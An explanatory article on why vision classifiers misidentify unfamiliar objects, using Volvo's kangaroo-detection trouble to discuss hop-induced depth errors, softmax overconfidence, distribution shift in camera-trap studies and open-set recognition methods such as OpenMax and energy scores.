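# Why perception systems misread unfamiliar objects: the kangaroo problem, open-set failure and what classifiers lack

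## The kangaroo case and the kinds of failure it stands for

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Most classifiers choose the name from a list that their developers fixed in advance, and engineers call these closed-set classifiers. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use them to tell cars, cyclists and animals apart. But no fixed list can cover everything that appears on roads. If a car whose software learned its categories in Europe drives in Australia, it will eventually encounter an animal that the software has no name for.

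Researchers disagree about what the software lacks when it misreads an unfamiliar object. Some think it needs a way to answer "none of these". Others think it was trained on too narrow a range of examples. A third group thinks a car should be able to drive safely around an object whether or not its software can identify it. A fourth view is that the software lacks an explanation of what the object is and what it will do next. The kangaroo entered this debate through a news story about Volvo and a lecture example, which illustrate different faults.

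### From camera image to brake

A car's software has to detect an animal, track it and predict its path before the car can brake for it. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on driving perception, defines object detection as a vehicle's ability to "identify and locate objects in its vicinity". Locating means marking a region of the image and working out where its contents are on the road. Identifying is classification, which means choosing a name for the object. Tracking then links the sightings from one video frame to the next into a single animal with a path and a speed, and prediction extends that path a little way into the future.

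*Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which focuses on stray cows and dogs on Indian roads, describes a simple form of the chain. If a detected animal is inside the car's lane, the system sends a stop alert at once. If the animal is outside the lane, the system tracks it and sends the alert only when the animal is near the lane and moving toward it.

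A network learns what a cow looks like from labelled images, not from written rules. Developers collect the images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The developers hold back some of the labelled images as test data, to measure how the network does on pictures it wasn't trained on. Usually the training and test images come from the same collection and share the same list of classes. Much driving research relies on KITTI, a dataset from German roads. *SalienDet* (2023) lists KITTI's eight classes as car, van, truck, pedestrian, person sitting, cyclist, tram and misc. None of these is an animal class, and misc covers things like trailers, not unknown objects in general. A detector could therefore get every KITTI test image right, and its score would still be no evidence of how it handles kangaroos or even cows.

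### What Volvo reported

In mid-2017, David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) that kangaroos were confusing the company's animal detection system. The system had first encountered moose in Sweden, and Engadget's *Volvo’s self-driving cars are thrown off by kangaroos* reported that it also responded to deer, elk and caribou. SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) quoted Pickett as saying of a hopping kangaroo that "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away", and it looks closer when it lands.

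The headlines were about self-driving cars, and Just Auto reported that the test vehicles were prototypes for autonomous driving. The detection technology was more modest, having grown out of City Safety, Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which warns an inattentive driver and then brakes hard if necessary.

At least one Volvo engineer had foreseen the difficulty. In GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), Hakan Abrahamsson, a Volvo manager, expected that the system would only need calibration to recognise Australian animals. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer, was more wary. In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, he noted that pedestrians at least stay on the surface, and said of animals: "If they jump, you have to take that into account". Yet at the launch of a new model in Sweden, he told CarsGuide he was sure that Volvo had the technology to detect a kangaroo "either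 standing or on the move", and that the main open question was what the car should then do.

In 2015 a Volvo team went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos. In its announcement, Volvo Cars described them as smaller and more erratic than moose. After 18 months of study, the company still had no reliable way to detect them on the road, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*.

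Volvo Australia's managing director, Kevin McCann, expected a solution by 2020, but Volvo does not appear to have announced one. On 26 August 2026 Volvo Cars introduced a Large Animal Alert, which warns other drivers when a large animal is on or near the road ahead. The feature is for Europe, the United States and Canada, and the announcement does not mention kangaroos. Smy reports in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that the company dropped lidar for 2026. Lidar measures range with laser light, so it would help with estimating distance.

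### Why a hop looks like a retreat

A single photograph shows the direction of each object but not its distance, because every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. Software that estimates distance from one photograph has to add an assumption, and a common one is that objects stand on the ground. *MonoGround* (2022), a method for locating objects in three dimensions with one camera, uses this assumption. It leaves only one possible position, the point where the line of sight meets the road.

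The formula appears in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019), a study of a network trained on KITTI. If a level camera with focal length f is at height H above flat ground, and an object touches the ground at a point y below the horizon in the image, the object's distance is fH/y. Nearer objects touch the ground lower in the image, so their y is larger.

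Now lift the object by a height z and leave its true distance d alone. Its lowest point is no longer H below the camera but H − z, so it appears at y = f(H − z)/d, higher in the picture than before. Put this into the formula and the focal length cancels:

estimated distance = dH / (H − z)

If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a kangaroo 20 m away has its feet 0.5 m in the air, the estimated distance is 20 × 1.4 / 0.9, or about 31 m. At these heights, the estimate is 56 per cent too high at every range. A higher camera reduces the error (from 2.5 m up, the estimate is 25 m). The estimate grows without limit as the feet approach the height of the camera, and above that height the line of sight to the feet never meets the road.

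Braking depends as much on how the distance reading changes as on the reading itself. An animal that rises half a metre and falls back under gravity spends about 0.64 seconds in the air. Suppose it hops straight across the road while a car approaches at 110 km/h, and the car is 20 m away at the top of the hop.

| Time since take-off | Height of feet | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
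| 0 s | 0 m | 29.8 m | 29.8 m |
| 0.16 s | 0.375 m | 24.9 m | 34.0 m |
| 0.32 s | 0.5 m | 20.0 m | 31.1 m |
| 0.48 s | 0.375 m | 15.1 m | 20.7 m |
| 0.64 s | 0 m | 10.2 m | 10.2 m |

As a car approaches a kangaroo, the animal at first seems to back away. Then its estimated distance drops by almost 24 m in under half a second, which would mean a closing speed near 180 km/h. In *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, Gilboy reports that kangaroos seem to Volvo's cars to approach and retreat rapidly in this way, and that the Swedish tests had not exposed the problem because moose stay roughly level with the surface they walk on.

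A network can learn the ground assumption without anyone programming it. Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from single images. They cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into others, changing the car's size, its vertical position, or both. When they changed both together, as real distance does, the estimates were close to correct. When they changed only the position, the estimates still tracked the distance but were slightly too high and more scattered. Changing only the size did not change the estimated distance. Van Dijk and de Croon note that they tested one network on one dataset.

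Much larger models also tend to treat objects higher in a picture as farther away. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn mostly from ordinary photographs, where this shortcut is usually right. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that the farther object was clearly higher in 81 per cent of the depth questions in a test built from real images, and clearly lower in 11 per cent. One large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, correctly answered 73.3 per cent of the first kind and 41.7 per cent of the second.

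A system can make this error even when it has the information to avoid it. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) built scenes in which vertical position pointed to the wrong object. A smaller model of the same family was right only 42.8 per cent of the time on these scenes, although a simple readout of its internal representations gave the correct order in 99 per cent of cases. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, found a gap of 10 to 22 percentage points on photographs for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash when the lower object was the farther one. None of these models drives a car, so the results help show how easily a system can make this error but do not establish what Volvo's software did.

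It is unclear why Volvo's software would have relied on the ground to judge distance, because the cars carried radar, which measures distance from the travel time of an echo. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* says that the radar measures the distance to the animal and, a few lines later, that the system uses the ground as its reference point, without explaining how the two fit together. Just Auto also names the road surface as the reference point. Gilboy says the distance comes from where the animal appears to stand and doesn't mention radar. All three drew on the ABC's story, so their agreement about the ground is weaker evidence than it seems. Volvo's own 2015 announcement said that the radar scanned for moving objects while the camera worked in parallel to detect their direction, but did not specify which sensor supplied the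 distance.

Perhaps the software had to match a radar echo to something in the camera image before braking, and it could not match an echo at 20 m to an animal that the camera placed at 31 m. That would reconcile the accounts, but no statement from Volvo confirms it. The geometry explains Pickett's remark well, but it is only a probable explanation of what went wrong inside the car.

### The kangaroo with no name

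The second kangaroo example comes from lecture slides that appear to be by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University. In it, a car trained in Europe meets a kangaroo in Australia. A closed-set classifier would misidentify this kangaroo even if the animal sat still on the road and the car measured its distance to the centimetre, because the classifier divides all of its probability among the labels it has. It therefore labels the kangaroo a deer, a pedestrian or whatever else on its list scores highest.

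A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Two kinds matter here. In covariate shift, known categories appear in new surroundings, light or poses, or in front of a new sensor, such as a moose in the glare of an Australian afternoon. A novel class is a category absent from training. A classifier learns from pairs of an image x and a label y, where y is one of K categories. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the correct label for a given image stays the same and is still one of the K. With a novel class, the correct label is outside the K, so any label the classifier can choose is wrong.

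Pickett's complaint doesn't fit neatly under either heading. The system would make the same distance error with a deer leaping a fence, even if it correctly classified the animal as a deer. By 2017 Volvo had a large stock of kangaroo footage it could use to train its system to recognize kangaroos, but that training would not change the estimated distance, dH/(H − z).

### Missed, misnamed, misplaced, mispredicted

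The story as people usually tell it runs four failures together, and there is some support for each of them in the record.

The car may miss the animal and register no obstacle. The World Economic Forum described the kangaroo case this way, saying the system "struggled to detect kangaroos". Volvo's owner information for the V90 gives this account some support. According to *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, the system works best on a large animal with a clear outline, directly side-on, standing still or walking slowly, and it cannot detect large animals that "run or move quickly". This also somewhat weakens the claim that it could handle deer and elk. MonoDepth missed objects too. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, the network's depth map showed flat road where the objects stood. The objects appeared once the experimenters painted a shadow beneath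 them, like the dark edge under nearly every car in KITTI.

The car may also detect the animal but misclassify it, as in Dietterich's case. This risk remains even if the system has a kangaroo category. Pickett observed that a kangaroo has quite different shapes when sitting, standing and moving, so a system that had learned only some of them would face covariate shift within a category it already had.

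In misplacement, the software detects the animal and may classify it correctly, but gets its position wrong, such as placing it 31 m away instead of 20 m.

Last, the car may detect, identify and locate the animal correctly and still mispredict its motion. McCann's account of the research, in Junkee's *Turns Out Self-Driving Cars Are Completely Baffled By Kangaroos*, is mostly about this problem. The engineers had come to gather data on how the animals "can move and behave". A forecast that assumes a steady pace and direction works for a walking moose but poorly for a kangaroo.

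One failure can easily lead to another. A tracker calculates speed from successive positions, so from the first two rows of the table it would calculate that the kangaroo was moving away from the car at about 95 km/h, and any forecast would start from that speed. Misclassifying an object can also spoil the forecast, as it did before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018. In Volvo's design, misclassifying an animal could also have the same result as failing to detect it. When CarAdvice's reporter asked whether it was inefficient to teach the system dozens of separate animals, Magnusson answered that recognition kept the car from braking for false alarms. A shape at the roadside might be a pedestrian or a flying plastic bag, and Volvo wanted the system to establish which it was before the car acted. Under that rule, the car would not brake for a kangaroo that matched nothing in its catalogue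 of threats, just as it would not brake for the bag.

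## Why a closed-set classifier gives familiar names to unfamiliar things

A closed-set classifier computes a score for every category on its list, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the category with the highest probability. Researchers generally agree that this is how it misnames unfamiliar objects, even if they disagree about what it lacks.

### From image to name

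A network receives an image as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Its layers turn that list into a much shorter list of features. A feature is a number that rises when some pattern appears in the image, such as fur or the rim of a wheel, though few features match anything so easy to describe. The example network in Dietterich's 2024 conference talk *AI in Open Worlds* has 1,024 features in the layer just before its output.

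The network then computes a logit, or raw score, for each category. It multiplies each feature by a weight for that category and adds up the results. If z_j is the value of feature j and w_jk is its weight for category k, the logit is

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_jk z_j

A feature with a positive weight counts in favour of the category, and one with a negative weight counts against it. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

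p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_m exp(ℓ_m)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one.

Suppose a classifier has only three categories: deer, cyclist and pedestrian. It processes a photograph of a deer and then one of a kangaroo, with these results:

| Photograph | Deer logit | Cyclist logit | Pedestrian logit | Probability of "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
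| Deer | 6 | 3 | 2 | 94% |
| Kangaroo | 3 | 0 | −1 | 94% |

For the deer, the three exponentials are about 403, 20 and 7, and 403 is 94 per cent of their sum. The kangaroo fits every category worse than the deer did, and its logits are all lower by 3. Each exponential is therefore smaller by the same factor, about 20, which cancels in the division and leaves "deer" at 94 per cent. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the 94 per cent measures how much better "deer" fits the image than "cyclist" or "pedestrian" does, and it can be high even when "deer" fits poorly.

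The lowest confidence this classifier can express is 33 per cent for each category, which happens when all three logits are equal.

Real networks produce pairs like this. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with a photograph of a house number, which was outside the network's training data. The softmax confidence was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the house number. The logits were further apart, and the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the house number. For the deer and the kangaroo in the table, this value would be about 6.1 and 3.1. Novelty scores mark an input as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold, and some of them use this information that softmax discards.

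A closed-set classifier names some unfamiliar images confidently and others with less confidence. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) notes that softmax probabilities tend to be lower for unknown classes, but that networks still often assign unknown classes to known ones with confidence. The scores for known and unknown classes therefore overlap. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), show results from a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some real digits.

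### What training rewards

During training, the network receives a penalty for each image, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For an image of a deer, the penalty is 0.06 if the network gives "deer" a probability of 94 per cent, and 2.3 if it gives 10 per cent. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. If the training images include no kangaroos, the network is never penalised for how it responds to one. Training therefore neither rewards nor discourages confidence about kangaroos, and the logits a kangaroo gets are a side effect of learning to sort other things.

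Dietterich says that closed-set training learns only the features it needs to separate the known classes. A network can tell deer, cyclists and pedestrians apart by detecting wheels, four legs and an upright body. A feature for a thick tail would not help separate these classes, so training would not push the network to learn one. When a kangaroo appears, its fur might then raise the deer logit and its upright stance the pedestrian logit, while its tail has no effect. Developers often start from a network already trained on a larger and more varied dataset, and that network may retain a tail feature. The output layer could still use that feature only to score the three known classes.

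Engineers call this approach discriminative training, because the network learns to discriminate between categories. Dietterich says in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) that this training assumes "the world consists of only, say, a thousand different kinds of objects".

More training data of the same kind may make this problem worse. Kumar reports an early experiment in which Dietterich's team tested a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on examples from novel classes. As the training data grew, the forest became very confident that these examples belonged to known classes. The team saw a similar effect when they tested a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, on character images from the computer game NetHack. A possible explanation is that extra examples sharpen the boundaries between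 known classes without adding any information about what lies outside them.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can become more confident as an image becomes less like anything in its training data. Suppose a classifier has a single feature, x, with the training deer all near x = 1 and the training pedestrians near x = −1, and the network learns a logit of 2x for deer and −2x for pedestrians. The probability of "deer" is then 1/(1 + exp(−4x)). At x = 1, among the training deer, it is 98.2 per cent. At x = 2, where there are no training images, it is 99.97 per cent, and it keeps rising as x increases. This classifier's confidence depends on distance from the boundary between the two classes, at x = 0, and not on whether any training example is nearby.

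Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks behaves this way. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

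Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the logit for category k is

α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The category with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other category, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends on exactly these gaps, so the probability of the leading category approaches 100 per cent.

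The proof works for almost every starting input, provided no region has the same v_k for two categories. Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet this condition. They also point out that dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't remove the effect, because the gaps between the logits still grow without limit.

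The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore tested real networks by scaling up random noise until a network gave 99.9 per cent confidence, then forcing the pixel values back into the valid range. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 99.9 per cent of the resulting images still got more than 95 per cent confidence. The theorem also doesn't cover some newer designs, such as vision transformers, which are not made only of linear pieces.

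Classifiers don't have to work like this. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink as the input gets farther from the training examples. When an input is far from all of those examples, every logit is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal.

A photograph of a kangaroo is not far away in the theorem's sense, because it has ordinary brightness, an ordinary road and an animal in the middle. The measurements that Hein and colleagues made on ordinary unfamiliar images are therefore more relevant to it. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with noise images mixed in, penalising the second for being confident about the noise images or slightly altered versions of them. The table gives the average probability of the top category.

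| Test images | Usual training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar categories) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday categories) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With usual training, the networks were less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but their confidence was still far above the 10 per cent that would mean no preference among ten categories. Training with noise almost completely removed this overconfidence on noise images and greatly reduced it on house numbers. It did not reduce it on the everyday categories in CIFAR-100, which are the images in the table most like the kangaroo case. These networks were small by current standards, so the exact percentages are of historical interest.

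### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

A classifier can also misname an animal that is on its list. The training penalty falls whenever a feature helps predict the label, whether the feature belongs to the animal or to the scenery. If most of the training cows stand in pasture, a feature that responds to grass will raise the cow logit and reduce the penalty. The classifier can then misname a cow on a beach because the grass is missing.

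In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on images of cows in different settings. For a cow in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

To measure the effect properly, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which biologists fix in place to take pictures when they sense heat or motion. Each camera photographs different animals against the same background, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures from even-numbered days at ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten and on pictures from nine new locations. They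 used the remaining location to decide when to stop training. Because all the cameras were in one region, the animals were the same and mainly the surroundings changed, so the test involved covariate shift with almost no novelty.

On whole images, with empty frames excluded, the classifier got 19.06 per cent wrong at the training locations and 41.04 per cent wrong at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. Cropping cut the gap between locations from 22 percentage points to 11, so scenery outside the box probably accounts for a good part of it, though some of the improvement may come from the animal filling more of the picture. Even on the crops, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, where the lighting, camera angle and background inside the box could all differ.

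The mix of species doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between old and new locations, because it was similar at both. More pictures from the same cameras barely helped. Accuracy on crops at new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Adding locations also made little difference once there were more than two, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

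In new places, performance fell less at locating animals than at naming them. A detector's average precision, which measures how well it locates animals, fell only from about 77 to 71 per cent, and the difference nearly disappeared when Beery and colleagues counted the most confident detection in each burst of pictures. The classifier could be confident in a wrong name, as when it called a bobcat in an unusual pose a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84.

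Later researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a result by Schneider and colleagues on Parks Canada images, in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent at its training locations to 68.7 per cent at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, says that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

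### How newer models do at new sites

Networks trained on far larger collections still pick up information about the setting. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the features of three widely used image networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. All three networks' features carried substantial information about the picture's style as well as the object in it. A classifier built on such features can still use the style as a shortcut.

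Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, tested newer models on crops from the images that Beery and colleagues collected. Several of these models build on CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of images paired with text. The table lists their error rates, converted from accuracies, beside the 2018 result.

| Model | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
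| Beery and colleagues' classifier (2018) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| CLIP with a new output layer | 21.9% | 32.8% |
| WildIng | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| WildCLIP | 8.3% | 15.5% |

WildCLIP, which retrains CLIP's image network on camera-trap pictures, did best of the newer models. It was no better than the 2018 classifier at familiar locations and made about a fifth fewer errors at new ones. The comparison is rough, because Santamaria and colleagues selected and cropped the images differently, but it shows that the gap between familiar and new locations has persisted through several generations of models.

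Santamaria and colleagues also report a much bigger drop. A version of CLIP with a small extra module, trained on animals from the Serengeti, reached 84.77 per cent accuracy on African images but only 16.17 per cent on American ones. The American test changed the animals as well as the scenery, so the drop combines covariate shift with new classes. The model could at least choose from the American names, because CLIP matches images to text. CLIP without the African training got 34.67 per cent on the same American images, so learning to separate African animals more than halved the model's accuracy on American ones.

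Results also vary widely between cameras. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can classify more than 800,000 species, at 546 camera traps, giving it the list of species to expect at each one. Its accuracy was above 90 per cent at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 per cent at another 162. Extra training on each camera's own past pictures did not reliably help. On 20 cameras that Jeon and colleagues examined closely, average accuracy on later pictures was 75.8 per cent without this training, 53.2 per cent with the simplest version of it and 82.2 per cent with a more careful version. Part of the problem was that scenery and species change with the seasons, so a camera's later pictures differ from its earlier ones.

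The best recent result, in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026), is much more encouraging. A model called DeepFaune-SSA named the species correctly in 90.1 per cent of 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which were in its training data. Its accuracy differed little between desert, savanna and woodland. The model first finds the animal with a general detector, then names it with a classifier for 33 African taxa (species or other biological groups). The paper compared it with three other models. Two of these trained on the same regional data but find and name animals in a single step. They managed about 55 per cent, mostly because they missed the animal altogether in a quarter of the images.

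SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, scored 53.0 per cent, but for a different reason. When it was uncertain, it gave a broader label such as "mammal" or the name of a family, and Fergus counted these as failures because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. The broader label was correct in 31.7 per cent of images. When SpeciesNet named a species, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time.

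So a well-designed model can now handle new scenery quite well. But the 90.1 per cent doesn't measure how it handles new animals, because Fergus kept only images whose labels matched one of the model's classes or a close relative.

### New animals in a familiar setting

An older project by Dietterich and his colleagues had the opposite problem. They wanted to check the health of streams by counting the insects in them, since the mix of species indicates which pollutants have been in the water. People netted the insects and photographed them in a laboratory, where they could control the background and lighting. Entomologists supplied about 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa for training. In work the team published in 2010 and 2011, the classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time.

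That figure covered only insects from the 54 taxa. Dietterich puts the number of freshwater insect species at about 1,200 in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The classifier would assign each of these to one of its 54 taxa.

In 2011 the team estimated that it could separate novel specimens from familiar ones with an equal error rate of 20 per cent. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system rejects 20 per cent of familiar specimens and accepts 20 per cent of novel ones. If a sample of 1,000 insects contained 800 from the 54 taxa and 200 from other taxa, a system without a threshold would count all 200 novel insects under false names. With the threshold, it would still count 40 of them, and it would also reject 160 insects that it should have counted. Both errors distort the mix of species, which the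 biologists wanted to measure. Dietterich concluded that the classifier would not be usable until the team dealt with novel classes.

The 20 per cent figure dates from 2011 and comes from hand-designed image features, so it is weak evidence of how well a current network would separate the same insects. Dietterich has since proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that modern networks detect novelty mainly through the absence of familiar features.

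## The first view: classifiers lack a way to say "none of these"

On the first view, Dietterich's insect classifier was unusable because its list of permitted answers didn't include "none of these". A classifier needs a way to reject an input, and developers can add one without knowing in advance which inputs it will have to reject.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) generalized the argument in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They distinguish classification, choosing between given classes, from recognition, picking out a few known classes among a much larger number of unlisted things. Driving calls for recognition, however long the list of classes. A class called "other" helps less than it seems to, because the examples in it have nothing in common. Scheirer and colleagues quote two earlier researchers: "each negative example is negative in its own way". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards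 Open Set Deep Networks*, add that developers can collect examples of the irrelevant things they know about, but not of things they have never thought of. But developers do know where their familiar examples lie, so they can stop a classifier from assigning a class to something far from that class's training examples.

### Open space risk

Suppose a classifier learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs. It draws a boundary between them and labels everything on one side "dog". That side has no far edge, so it takes in raccoons and anything else that happens to fall there. Scheirer and colleagues use the term open space for the region far from any known example, and they measure how much of it a classifier claims. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input x as a dog and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk is

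R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here O is the open space that the classifier labels "dog", and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of dogs. The risk is the fraction of the region labeled "dog" that is open space.

For example, the one-feature classifier from the previous section labels everything above x = 0 "deer", although its training deer lie near x = 1. Suppose that values between 0.5 and 1.5 count as familiar and that x never exceeds 10. The classifier accepts a stretch of length 10, of which 9 is open space, so the risk is 90 per cent. A second boundary at x = 2 shortens the accepted stretch to 2 and cuts the risk to 50 per cent. Boundaries at exactly 0.5 and 1.5 would reduce the risk to zero, but the classifier would then reject a slightly unusual deer at x = 1.6.

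Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a balance. Some classes appear only after training, and the task is to find the function f that minimises

R_O(f) + c R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and c is a constant that sets how much this error counts. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, works much like the example. It adds a second boundary on the far side of the class and then adjusts both.

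The definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in what space. Later methods differ mainly in these two choices. Most leave the trained network unchanged and add a novelty score.

### Thresholds on softmax

The simplest rule is to reject an image if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they found that this probability tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. The rule needs no retraining, and researchers still use it as the baseline for new methods.

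Bendale and Boult object that this rule rejects uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. As Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) put it in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier may be uncertain about a blurred deer even though deer are on its list. In the previous section's example, the kangaroo and the deer both got 94 per cent, so no threshold on softmax could accept the deer and reject the kangaroo.

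### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's alternative, OpenMax, measures how far an image is from the typical member of a class. It uses the network's list of logits for the image, which they call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs, so each class has a typical pattern of logits.

To prepare OpenMax, developers take the training images of each class that the network classified correctly and average their activation vectors. They then measure how far each of these images is from the average and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20. The fitted curve describes how far genuine members of the class stray from its average. For a new image at distance d from the average of class j, it gives

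W_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j)

where τ_j, λ_j and κ_j come from the fit. W_j is close to 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 beyond them, and OpenMax treats it as the probability that the image is an outlier.

OpenMax then lowers the scores of the α highest-scoring classes, with α = 10 in the main experiments. It multiplies the score of the class ranked i by

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) W(d)

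The top class can lose up to 90 per cent of its score, and lower-ranked classes can lose less. The total amount the known classes lose becomes the score of an added class, "unknown". Softmax then converts all the scores, including the one for "unknown", into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The kangaroo's logits are 3 for deer, 0 for cyclist and −1 for pedestrian. If its activation vector is far enough from the deer average to make ω 0.1, the deer score falls to 0.3 and "unknown" gets 2.7. With the other two scores unchanged, softmax gives "unknown" 85 per cent and "deer" 8 per cent. For the photograph of a real deer, W is near 0, "unknown" scores 0 and "deer" keeps 93 per cent.

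Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, because the outlier probability can only rise as an image moves away from the class average. That distance is measured between activation vectors, so if the network gives a kangaroo nearly the same scores as it gives a deer, the distance is small and OpenMax accepts the kangaroo as a deer. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the system is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one.

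The test of OpenMax used AlexNet, an early image network, and 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 categories AlexNet was trained on, 15,000 from 360 unfamiliar categories, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did (a gain of 4.3 percentage points) and 9,847 more than the network with no way to reject anything (12.3 points).

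### The largest logit and the energy score

A simpler remedy is to apply the threshold before softmax. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used the largest logit as the score. This score outperformed earlier methods on every large-scale task they tried, with hundreds of classes and high-resolution images, some from simulated driving.

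A rearrangement of the softmax formula shows what the largest logit recovers. If ℓ_max is the largest logit and p_max the largest probability, then

ℓ_max = ln p_max + ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

The last term is the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The two terms are −0.07 and 6.07 for the deer, and −0.07 and 3.07 for the kangaroo. Only the second term contains evidence that the kangaroo is unfamiliar, so a threshold of 4.5 on the largest logit accepts the deer and rejects the kangaroo.

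The energy score uses only that second term, with its sign reversed:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

Familiar images tend to have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. If developers have some examples of unfamiliar images, they can also retrain the network to widen this gap, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes.

The scores can disagree. Suppose a second kangaroo stands upright, and the classifier gives it logits of 3 for pedestrian, 3 for deer and −1 for cyclist. The last column of the table gives the average gap between the largest logit and the others, a score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

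| Image | Largest softmax | Largest logit | Energy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 94% | 6 | −6.1 | 3.5 |
| Kangaroo | 94% | 3 | −3.1 | 3.5 |
| Upright kangaroo | 50% | 3 | −3.7 | 2 |

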